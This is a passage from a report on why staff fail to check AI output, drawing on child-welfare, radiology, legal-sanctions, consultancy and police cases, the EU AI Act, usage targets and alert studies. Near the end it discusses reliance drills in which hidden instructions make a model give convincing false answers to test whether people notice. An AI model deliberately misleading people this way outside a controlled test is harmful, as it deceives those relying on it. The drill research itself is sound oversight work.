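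The county asked supervisors for reasons only when they disagreed with the score, so agreeing was easier, even for those who had thought carefully. If the county wanted supervisors to reflect, it could have asked for reasons in a random sample of cases, including some where they had followed the score, so that agreeing saved them no effort.

These workers still watched for the tool's mistakes. They looked for details it couldn't take into account, such as that a father who raised the score was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also knew that divorced parents who kept reporting each other could push a score up. They doubted the score and looked into the case, the first two of the three steps that Blanchard and colleagues distinguish, but felt unable to take the third and act on what they had found. More training in how AI fails would not have helped much with that third step,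 although the staff did want to know more about how the tool worked.

Workers who agreed with a score against their own judgement weren't necessarily relying on it too much, because the score may have been right. The researchers didn't follow up what happened to the children. An earlier analysis of the hotline's records by De-Arteaga and colleagues, cited by Kawakami and colleagues, found that workers as a group reliably spotted and overrode erroneous scores. The pressure may have changed relatively few decisions, but it isn't possible to tell from 13 interviews how many.

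Caseworkers in Douglas County were more willing to disregard a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of their discussions. The caseworkers took notice of very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they usually kept the decision and said the tool gave too much weight to the family's history or lacked context.

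Transcripts show what people said while deciding, which is better evidence than what they recall in an interview. However, a caseworker who agreed with a score only to avoid attention would be unlikely to say so in front of colleagues. The two counties may also have treated disagreement differently. Together, the studies suggest that staff don't automatically defer to a score, but that an employer can make them more inclined to defer by monitoring how often they disagree.

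### Time and material for questioning the AI

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes three departments of one American teaching hospital where doctors responded to AI in different ways. Over ten months from January 2019, a researcher spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists. The study covered 40 radiologists and more than 1,000 cases. In each department, radiologists made an initial judgement before looking at the AI's result, which usually differed from their own judgement and came with no explanation.

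Radiologists looking for lung cancer took these disagreements seriously. They zoomed in on the area the AI had marked, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. Sometimes they changed their minds. One doctor accepted two of the three marks he hadn't expected and rejected the third.

Radiologists looking for breast cancer usually glanced at the area the AI had marked and dismissed it. They each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, averaging under three minutes per patient. An extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and 40 minutes to the day. One doctor said of the AI's result, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

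The AI could add to the doctors' work much more easily than it could reduce it. If it marked something new, they had another area to examine. If it found nothing where a doctor had seen something worrying, she still felt she couldn't cancel the biopsy. Under those conditions, even an accurate tool might seem like another task.

In the third department, radiologists estimated the age of children's bones by comparing a single hand X-ray with pictures in a textbook. When the AI disagreed, they could only look at the same X-ray and pictures again, and they rarely changed their estimate. They made only seven or eight of these estimates a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses.

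The lung radiologists questioned the AI despite strong pressure to work quickly, and Lebovitz and colleagues describe no policy that protected their time. The researchers suggest three influences: how much the tool reduced doctors' uncertainty, how little time they had, and how much other material they could examine. The departments differed in all three, so the comparison can't show how much each mattered.

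The last of these is the easiest for an employer to overlook. Like the bone-age radiologists, a claims handler who has time to check a draft but nothing to check it against can do little more than reread it.

These departments are better evidence about whether people engage with AI than about whether they rely on it too much. The radiologists who didn't investigate the AI's results mostly ignored them and kept their own opinions, as doctors do with many alerts. For a busy handler, by contrast, the easiest thing is to send the assistant's draft. Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term patient health records, so they couldn't tell whether the lung radiologists' extra work led to better diagnoses.

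### Evidence that could connect targets to ignored warnings

None of these accounts shows that a target caused anyone to ignore an uncertainty warning. The sales representative blamed a quota, but nobody examined the work. The Allegheny staff described pressure to agree with a score, not to ignore a warning that the score may be wrong. At Amazon, the leader boards changed some people's behavior, but there is no published count of the errors those people let through.

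Comparing companies that have usage targets with companies that don't wouldn't show what effect the targets have, because companies with targets may also have better tools, more enthusiastic staff or heavier workloads. Amazon's withdrawal of its leader boards might have been more informative if someone had measured how much faulty code developers accepted before and after. Even then, the publicity, the message from a senior executive and the cost of computing could each have changed developers' behaviour.

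The insurer could run a cleaner test by dropping a prompt target in a random half of its teams for several months, while keeping the assistant, the flags and the number of customers per handler the same. The log would record how often handlers opened the policy before sending a flagged draft. Auditors who didn't know which teams had the target would check a sample of accepted and rejected drafts, and count the errors handlers accepted and the good drafts they rejected.

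If handlers without the target opened the policy more often and sent fewer errors in the same kinds of letter, the target had probably been discouraging checks. If they checked no more than before but sent fewer errors because they had stopped using the assistant for complicated claims, the target had led them to use AI for unsuitable work. The insurer would then need to decide which letters the assistant should draft, and a campaign about heeding warnings wouldn't fix this. Interviews would still help explain why some teams changed and others didn't, preferably if conducted by someone with no say in the handlers' reviews.

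## Cases in which staff had been warned and errors still got through

A judge or an inspector can press people to explain why they skipped a check, even if they would decline to tell a researcher. Four recent cases, involving two American law firms, a consultancy working for the Australian government and an English police force, have left records of this kind, some much fuller than others. All four became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often staff who have been warned let errors through. They are more useful for showing who was supposed to check and why the check failed.

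### Three lawyers and five false citations

In May 2025, lawyers at the firm Butler Snow, who were defending a former head of Alabama's prison system, filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT. The sanctions order in *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025) includes sworn accounts from everyone involved.

In June 2023, the firm's general counsel warned every lawyer by email that a language model's output could look "perfectly researched and logical" and still be wrong. Lawyers who wanted to use a language model for research needed written permission from the head of their practice group and had to check the results by traditional methods. Some of the firm's lawyers had published articles on the dangers.

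Matthew Reeves, a partner, knew about the policy but used ChatGPT to find cases supporting two legal points, and added them to the drafts without looking them up. William Cranford, who had written the drafts and would file them, read the additions for grammar and typing errors. He didn't normally check citations that a supervisor had added. William Lunsford, the head of the practice group, did not review the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday night and approved it within about 15 minutes. He explained that Reeves had already reviewed it, and that he would have read it more closely if he had been the only reviewer.

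The group's custom was that whoever added a citation checked it. That saves time as long as everyone follows it, but it meant nobody else would check Reeves's additions. According to Cranford, the changes to the second motion weren't marked, so a reader couldn't have seen at a glance which citations were new.

It is unclear whether time pressure contributed. Reeves returned the second set of changes at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning, which suggests a busy week, but none of the three blamed a deadline. The judge, Anna Manasco, thought even a spot check would have exposed the problem.

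The permission rule may have falsely reassured the firm. Lunsford had never received a request to use ChatGPT for research, perhaps because nobody in his group used it or because those who did never asked. Reeves testified that he had started with family trips and his son's college search, then moved on to background research for work. If his account is accurate, his use of ChatGPT resembles the drift Vaughan described at NASA, where each step that did no visible harm made the next seem ordinary. But Reeves was facing sanctions when he testified, and he also maintained that these were the only two times he had used AI citations without checking them.

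### A compulsory course

Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, requires its lawyers to complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and it tracks who has completed them. The modules include the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual repeats the duty to check.

Even so, a motion that Sullivan & Cromwell filed on 9 April 2026 contained AI fabrications. In a letter to the bankruptcy court, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), Andrew Dietderich apologised on the firm's behalf and admitted that its AI policies had not been followed. A separate citation review had also missed the errors.

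That process also missed some apparently human mistakes. Dietderich attached corrections for 21 paragraphs of the motion, including page numbers, dates and quotations, but did not say which errors were the AI's and which were the lawyers'. More training on AI fabrications would therefore have addressed only part of the problem. A reviewer who compared each citation with its source could have caught both kinds of error.

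Dietderich did not identify who used the AI or who reviewed the citations. The motion asked for emergency relief, so time was probably short, but he didn't blame haste. We therefore can't tell whether the reviewers rushed, looked only at the format of the citations, or assumed the drafter had checked them.

### References as a formatting job

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review its system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Letters and emails in the department's *Documents released under FOI* show that it had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to complete citations and summarise a court case, and accepted that this had probably contributed to errors in the report. The false references included two books, one of them cited on five pages, attributed to the legal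 scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed.

The department's letter describes both jobs as "publishing-related tasks". Someone who thinks of references as formatting may see no reason to open the cited books. But the summary of the court case was part of the report's content, and Deloitte later had to revise it.

Deloitte acknowledged that staff had not followed its internal policy on telling clients about its use of AI. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) also accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The published correspondence doesn't identify who was responsible for checking the references, or mention a deadline or any training. It also doesn't establish that the staff had been warned about accuracy, so this case is weaker evidence about ignored warnings than the two from law firms.

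### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a council safety group a report on the risks of a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. According to the report, Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026) reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee attributed the claim to a Microsoft Copilot search. The chief constable had told Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, that the force had not used AI for the report.

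The chair of the Home Affairs Committee told the House of Commons that the force was considering AI at the time but had not authorised it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Cooke's letter doesn't record whether the person who ran the search had any training or noticed a disclaimer. A ban or a delay in authorising AI can make checking harder, because colleagues don't expect AI errors and the person who used it has a reason not to mention it. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, the chief constable repeatedly told MPs that the force had not used AI, then admitted that it had. He may not have known about the AI use when he denied it.

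The force had a dedicated intelligence structure that should have validated the material, but some of it bypassed that structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The force wrote the report amid strong public criticism, for a meeting eight days after the safety group had advised against admitting away fans, but Cooke did not blame the timetable.

The AI error probably mattered less than some headlines suggested. The force's oral briefing on the day of the original advice didn't mention the false match, although Cooke thought commanders would already have had the report's inaccuracies in mind. He listed eight inaccuracies and attributed only the false match to AI. Another was the claim that 5,000 officers had policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Dutch police told his inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000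 officers in connection with a match in Paris. Cooke concluded that the force had been looking for evidence to support what it already believed about the fans.

### Who noticed, and what changed

Deloitte repaid the final instalment, about A$97,600, of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reported. West Midlands Police suspended Copilot and referred itself to the police conduct watchdog, according to *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

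| Organisation | Who found the AI errors | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Butler Snow | The opposing side, eight days after the first motion | Sent a reminder; promised more training and a check of every citation before filing |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Another law firm, about a week after filing | Rechecked its other filings in the case; began reviewing its training and checks |
| Deloitte | An academic, whose concerns reached the department seven weeks after the report's date | Corrected the report; repaid the final instalment |
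| West Midlands Police | Not identified in Cooke's letter | Suspended Copilot |

Butler Snow's promised check is the most specific of these changes, because it would require someone to confirm that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant, wherever it came from. The firm also intended to make clear that junior lawyers must verify anything they sign, even if it comes from a senior colleague. But a junior lawyer may still be reluctant to question a partner's work, and there is no evidence yet on whether the check works.

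Suspending Copilot removes one source of false information, but it would not have prevented the error about the 5,000 officers. Deloitte's experience suggests that checking can be difficult even after a public embarrassment. Its chief risk officer directed an independent review of the report, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the corrected version in October 2025. According to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page (2025), that version was replaced in February 2026 because of further corrections, which the page does not describe.

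In the three cases where the record identifies who noticed the error, it was someone outside the organisation who had the knowledge and a reason to check. The claims handler's customer, however, asked about the deadline because he didn't know it, and will probably believe the answer. Errors like hers are therefore less likely to come to light than false citations in a lawsuit. Cases in which someone heeded a warning and corrected the draft leave almost no public record.

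The Alabama case gives some idea of how hard such errors are to find by sampling. An outside firm assigned 28 lawyers to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings by the Butler Snow lawyers and found no other fabrications. If five of 2,400 citations were false, a manager who checked 100 at random would have had only about a one in five chance of finding any. Asking Cranford how he checked a partner's citations would have immediately revealed that he didn't. Someone outside the group would have had to ask, since Lunsford already knew about the custom and saw nothing wrong with it.

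### What the cases have in common

Only the Alabama record shows directly that each person left the checking to someone else. The firm had told its lawyers to verify AI output, but two of the three didn't know AI had been used. A warning to the person using the tool can't help colleagues who later receive the text with no sign of its source. Likewise, if a handler pasted the assistant's "60 days" into a letter and sent it to a supervisor for approval, the supervisor wouldn't know the figure came from AI.

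Staff also seem to have used AI to support things they already believed or had already written. Reeves used ChatGPT to find support for legal points in Butler Snow's motions, and the firm pointed out that real cases did support those points. Deloitte used AI to complete references, and the police were building a case for a decision they had already recommended. People have little reason to doubt an answer that agrees with them, which may help explain why general warnings did so little here. But this pattern appears in only three cases, and Dietderich did not explain what the lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell wanted from the AI.

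### How courts assign responsibility

Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries have treated AI fabrications as a failure by professionals to check their work, and have not accepted the tool's error as an excuse. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a motion normally certifies under Rule 11 that they have made reasonable inquiries into the law, and they can't delegate that duty. Some judges have therefore sanctioned lawyers who did not know that a colleague had used AI.

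Manasco relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers because Rule 11 didn't apply to the Alabama motions, which concerned discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Using that power requires a finding of bad faith or something equivalent, which she made for Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford. She reprimanded them publicly, removed them from the case, referred them to their licensing authorities, and ordered them to send her decision to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases.

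The firm's warnings counted against Reeves because he had ignored them, but they helped the firm. Manasco released it without sanction because it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. Employers therefore have a reason to issue warnings even if the warnings don't make anyone check AI output. This protection may be narrow, however, because Rule 11 makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

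A warning to staff may also do little to protect an employer against a customer's claim. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The insurer would likewise find it hard to defend itself by blaming its assistant, or by pointing to the line beneath the chat window, if a customer was told that he had 60 days.

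Manasco chose severe sanctions partly because she thought fines had failed. Most of the fines she cited were between $500 and $5,000, and she argued that if fines worked, there would be fewer cases. But the number of cases also depends on how many lawyers use AI. If fines halved the rate of false citations while the number of lawyers using AI for research tripled, the number of cases would still rise by 50%.

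Later cases don't show that her tougher approach failed, either. Sullivan & Cromwell filed its motion less than nine months after her decision, and Delaware Courts (2026) describes another brief with fictitious citations, which the opposing side identified in January 2026. But nobody knows how many lawyers read about the Alabama sanctions and looked up a citation they would otherwise have trusted. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect in the flight simulator experiments, but their licences weren't at risk.

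### Duties under the EU AI Act

Courts usually act after an error, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations to prepare their staff beforehand. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, which use them in their work. The insurer would be a deployer.

Article 4, on AI literacy, originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, taking into account their experience, their training and how they will use the system. This duty took effect on 2 February 2025 and covered ordinary AI office assistants as well as riskier systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, that would instead have had the Commission and national governments encourage such training. Guides written in 2025 describe the original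 duty, so employers should check the final amended wording.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. The Alabama motions had no separate verification, since each lawyer relied on someone else.

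Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so training alone is not enough. More knowledge of AI would not have solved the problem for the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who doubted some of the tool's scores but felt unable to override them freely, or for the radiologists reading breast scans, who had under three minutes for each patient.

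The final Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that drafts letters about burst pipes is probably not high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 would not protect the insurer's customers even then. The two articles probably would not have covered most of the AI uses in the four cases either, if the cases had happened in the EU.

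### Whether legal duties lead to more checking

There appears to be no direct evidence that these duties change how often staff check AI output. Nobody can measure the effect of the high-risk duties yet, because they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 4 already applies, but a rise in the number of people trained would not show that they check more. Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to complete their training and still filed the motion, and the experiments on AI-literacy courses give little reason to expect that teaching general facts about AI will help much.

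The closest evidence on the awareness that Article 14 describes comes from Skitka's simulated cockpit. Students who had learned about overreliance followed fewer wrong instructions, but they still followed more than two in five. They had just received the lesson, whereas an employee might have had it a year earlier.

Article 26 could achieve more if regulators interpret "support" to include time and access to sources. A regulator can easily confirm that the insurer has appointed an overseer and sent her on a course, but will find it harder to check whether she has ten minutes to open the policy or what happens to her when she holds a letter back. If inspectors ask only for proof of the appointment and the course certificate, employers will have little reason to provide other support.

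## Field studies of changed targets, alerts, feedback and drills

Without waiting for a regulator, an employer can lower a target, switch off some alerts, show people how they compare with colleagues or plant errors in drafts, and see whether staff check AI output more often. It is hard to know, though, what would have happened without the change. Most of the evidence is also about related behaviour, such as how many questions staff asked or how many antibiotics doctors prescribed, rather than checking itself.

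### Halving a usage target

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device maker in China where confusion over a memo created a comparison much like the one the insurer could get by dropping a prompt target in half its teams. In March 2025 the company introduced an internal AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files, but only 14.8% of eligible staff tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short received a formal warning the first time and faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay if it happened again.

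By the end of June, 59.1% of staff had tried the assistant, but many were plainly filling a quota. Among people who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220, with a rush in the last few working days. About 31% of queries either exactly repeated one the same person had submitted that month or had nothing to do with work. The true share of wasted queries was probably higher, because reworded questions counted as new.

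Staff complained that 200 queries took too long, and in July headquarters cut the target to 100. It announced the change in a memo that some branches treated as an order and others as a suggestion. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched immediately, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December.

The staggered timing allows a fairer comparison than looking only at use before and after the change. Suppose, with invented figures, that average use falls from 110 queries to 75 in a branch that switches in July, and from 105 to 100 in a branch that keeps the old target. Use in the first branch fell by 35 queries, but it would probably have fallen by about five without the switch, so the estimated effect is a drop of 30. Gong and colleagues made this kind of comparison for every month as more branches switched.

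The method assumes that use would have changed by similar amounts in both sets of branches if none had switched. Before the change, the trends in both sets were similar. Branches that later switched averaged 88 queries per employee a month at that point and those that never did averaged 67, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the switch dates were not random, and a well-run branch may have acted on the memo sooner and improved in other ways too.

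The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30% of the average. About 26 of the 29 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by an estimated 2.7, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 fewer to six more, so the firm may have lost some worthwhile use. An analysis that allowed for a different trend in each branch found a larger fall.

Monthly sales rose by 7% among the 500 or so sales staff whose results the researchers could see. The time saved seems too small to explain this, since even someone who went from 200 queries a month to 100, at two minutes each, would save less than three and a half hours, or about 2% of working time. Avoiding the end-of-month rush may have helped more if that was also when sales staff were trying to close deals. The estimate comes from only eight branches, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 14%, so an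 employer can't count on a gain of the same size.

The study can't show whether staff became more or less likely to ignore uncertainty warnings, because Gong and colleagues did not observe whether anyone used or checked the answers. The lower target may have removed 26 queries a month whose answers nobody read, leaving the number of unchecked answers in real work unchanged, or it may have given people time to check. The query log would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the firm would have had to record something else, such as how often staff opened the document behind an answer.

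The study also does not show that firms should have no target. The waste came largely from requiring people to make more queries than they had questions to ask. First-time use rose steeply after the original requirement took effect, although there was no comparison group because it took effect everywhere at once. An employer that wants people to try a tool may reasonably set a modest target for a few months.

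### Doubling an output target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set a target for output instead of AI use. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the main version. That review is a way of checking work, so the company's records show what happened to checking as output rose.

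The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In the tenth month after the announcement, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. That calculation uses the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

The announcement seems to have had little direct effect. Output rose mainly as individual developers started using AI and gained experience with it. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI had raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The company had no group of engineers without the target, so there is no way to tell how much of the remaining increase came from the target and how much from better models or other changes.

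Reviewers could not keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Because the number of pull requests tripled, these percentages understate how much code went unread. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of those had no human review. Reviewers commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the original 100, so they were doing more careful reviewing in total, but it covered a much smaller share of the work.

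Reverts, in which developers undo a change they have merged, did not rise as a share of pull requests. He and colleagues also describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Neither figure is strong evidence about unnoticed errors, because a pull request is easy to merge if nobody examines it, and developers only undo a change after someone finds a fault. The researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the new code would be to maintain, and they claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

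When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. This fits overload better than misplaced trust, which would probably have led reviewers to let AI-written code through more readily. The comparison is limited because by the end of the period about 90% of pull requests carried the company's AI label, and the rest may have been unusual. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically, so some of the missing reviews reflect that decision rather than neglect.

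*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and that rate held steady. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people accounted for it. Contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents at once, had review rates below 30%. But colleagues had reviewed only about half of these people's work in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't be the only reason for the low rate.

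The insurer could have the same problem even if nobody became careless. Suppose it doubles the number of letters each handler must send, while a supervisor still asks questions about 20 letters a month. The supervisor works as hard as before but checks half the share of letters. A paper by He and colleagues recommends setting targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. It also recommends deciding in advance which work can skip human review, which seems better than leaving work unreviewed because of a backlog.

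### Fewer alerts, better responses and less harm

Some hospitals have a committee that decides which alerts to keep, change or retire. In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) review research on how digital systems affect nurses' work. They list alerts that require no action as a source of extra burden, and conclude that nurses' own digital skills can't make up for inadequate staffing, poor usability or unclear accountability. They say a hospital needs formal representation for nurses, clear rights to make decisions, specialist staff, and a way to escalate problems. They describe their framework as a way of organising the evidence, not a tested causal model, so it doesn't establish that a committee with these features would make staff respond better to alerts.

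Such a committee can easily mistake a shorter list of alerts for success. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ward gets 1,000 alerts a week and 70 of them point to a real problem. Staff act on 100 alerts, including 35 of the 70, and override the other 900, going ahead despite the alert. The committee then retires 610 of the weekly alerts. Staff had always overridden 600 of these, which were irrelevant. The other 10 pointed to real problems, and staff had acted on five of them.

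| | Before | After, if staff behave as before |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a week | 1,000 | 390 |
| Override rate | 90% | 76% |
| Real problems staff act on | 35 | 30 |

The number of alerts and the override rate have both improved, but staff now miss five more real problems a week. To catch as many as before, they would have to act on 35 of the 60 remaining alerts that flag real problems, or 58% instead of 50%. They may well do so if fewer interruptions leave them more attention for each alert. The committee can only find out by having someone review a sample of cases, including some where the old alert would have appeared.

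Staff may act on more real alerts without reducing harm to patients. A pharmacist might already have been catching the same dosing errors before the drug reached the patient, so the better response would save the pharmacist some work but change little for patients. If nobody else was catching the errors, even a small improvement could matter a great deal. A hospital therefore needs to count injuries as well as responses to alerts, although serious injuries are rare enough that detecting a change on a single ward might take years.

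In the hospital logs from Ancker's study, clinicians who received fewer reminders accepted a larger share of them, which gives some reason to expect people to respond better when they have fewer alerts. But the study compared clinicians with each other and didn't test the effect of removing reminders. The hospital that introduced TREWS also switched off an old sepsis alert, but it made too many other changes for us to attribute the high response to removing that alert.

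A committee could start by turning off the alerts that staff are usually right to dismiss. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, these would include many drug-allergy alerts but not alerts about kidney function. The insurer could do the same with its assistant's flags if its supplier contract allows it. It would be safest to keep recording the retired flags for a few months without showing them to handlers, so that an auditor could see which errors they would have caught.

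### Written reasons and comparisons with colleagues

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds that the drugs can't cure. Meeker, Linder and colleagues tested three ways to discourage this in a randomised trial of 47 American practices (*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, 2016). One measure required clinicians to type a justification when they prescribed an antibiotic for a condition that didn't call for one. Another sent them emails comparing their prescribing with that of their peers. Both reduced prescribing compared with control practices, according to a 2017 summary of the same title on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. The third measure, which suggested alternative treatments, was not effective.

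An earlier pilot of the same measures shows why the control practices were essential. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate of antibiotic prescribing for conditions that didn't need it fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year, but none of the three measures had a significant effect on that rate. A clinic looking only at its own figures would have credited the measures with the fall. All the clinicians had taken a short course beforehand and were taking part in a study, which may have been enough to change what they did.

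Without a control group, feedback that helps can also look like a failure. *Sustainability of healthcare professionals' adherence to clinical practice guidelines in primary care*, a 2022 review, describes a trial by Trietsch and colleagues in which doctors received feedback on their testing and prescribing. Nine months later, inappropriate orders had risen by 20% among those doctors, but by 66% in the control group.

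*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a 2020 review, found that peer comparison improved prescribing in four of seven randomised studies. Two of the three that found no benefit were pilots, which may have been too small to detect one.

The effects usually last only partly after the measures stop. In the 12 months after the trial by Meeker and colleagues ended, inappropriate prescribing rose relative to the control practices, where it fell from 14% to 12%, according to Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017). The effect of peer comparison lasted better than that of written justification. The researchers gave two possible reasons, according to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*: the peer comparison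 emails had not depended on a prompt in the medical record, and doctors may have come to see careful prescribing as part of who they were. The researchers also warned that the remaining effect might fade further.

*Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* describes a similar pattern at 31 clinics in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Clinicians attended one educational session and then received monthly emails comparing their prescribing with their peers', until the funding ran out in October 2018. They prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of relevant visits before the programme and 23.0% during it. Over the 14 months after it ended, the rate was 28.9%, so about half the improvement was lost. Every clinic took part in the programme, so there was no control group for the later period, and some of the change may have had other causes.

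None of these programmes involved AI, and copying them for AI drafts would be harder than it looks. When only one choice requires written reasons, people tend to avoid it. That helped with antibiotics because guidelines had already established which prescriptions were usually wrong. In Allegheny County, staff had to explain only rejections of the tool's score, which made it easier to agree with it. If an insurer asked handlers to justify every rejected draft, they would probably accept more drafts, including faulty ones. It would do better to ask handlers for the policy clause behind any deadline given in a letter, whether or not they accepted the draft.

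Peer comparison has the same weakness. If the insurer emails each handler her rejection rate next to the team's average, handlers will drift towards the average, though nobody knows whether it is right. It would be more useful to tell her the share of deadlines she looked up, based on an audit of a few letters a month. Judging by the antibiotic programmes, the insurer would have to keep sending these emails, since much of the benefit may disappear within a year or so of stopping.

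### Planting errors to see who notices

An employer that can't tell which real drafts are wrong could make some wrong on purpose. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose this as a routine test. They define overreliance more narrowly than most researchers, as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A fair drill therefore plants only errors that the person could have avoided without the AI. In the claims office, it would work like this:

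1. The insurer chooses the errors. They should be serious enough to matter but not so obvious that anyone would notice them, such as 60 days for 30. Someone can edit drafts by hand, or hidden instructions can tell the model to give a false answer and make it sound convincing.
2. It assesses the risk. An unannounced drill in ordinary work gives the most realistic result but could mislead a customer. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.
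3. It runs the drill. In their own example, in which doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, about one email in 1,000 contains a planted error and the system stops any email from going out during the drill. A doctor who tries to send the faulty one has failed.
4. It looks for side effects, including any planted error that got through, and explains the exercise to the people involved.
5. It responds to failures, first by telling the person what they missed. Repeated failures might lead to a course on checking. If many people fail, the employer should consider changing the job, or withdrawing the AI.

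Drills could damage trust as well as accuracy. Hunter and colleagues worry that staff who might be tricked at any moment will become anxious, that some will start rejecting good output, and that others will switch to AI tools their employer can't monitor. Switching would be particularly bad for the insurer, which would lose the log and its control over customers' data. A handler who spots a real error might also assume it is another test and not report it.

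Drills seem better for assessing a team than a person. At one planted error per 1,000 drafts, a handler would face about 12 a year. A handler who catches half of all errors could easily catch anywhere from three to nine of those 12, and one who catches three-quarters could also catch nine. Discipline based on such results would depend largely on chance. But a team of 50 handlers would face 600 planted errors a year, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about four percentage points.

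Planted errors this rare would barely change the odds that a draft is wrong, since the insurer's 1,000 drafts already contained 50 errors and the drill would raise that to 51. If staff checked more, it would have to be because of the feedback or because they expected someone to ask.

A simple drill also doesn't test whether staff heed an uncertainty warning. If the planted error carries no flag, the drill tests whether the handler assumes an unflagged draft is correct. To test the flags, the insurer would have to flag some planted errors and not others, and also flag some sound drafts to see whether she discards them. Errors that auditors had found in real drafts would make better material than invented ones, since a model told to mislead may make different mistakes from one in normal use.

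Hunter and colleagues proposed a trial but did not run it, so they have no evidence that drills reduce overreliance. In their design, at least 150 medical students would have an hour to answer 50 to 100 difficult questions. One group would have no AI, a second would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. The drill would have helped if the third group relied less on bad advice than the second without scoring worse overall. Such a trial could show an effect within the hour, but not whether staff would tolerate drills for a year.

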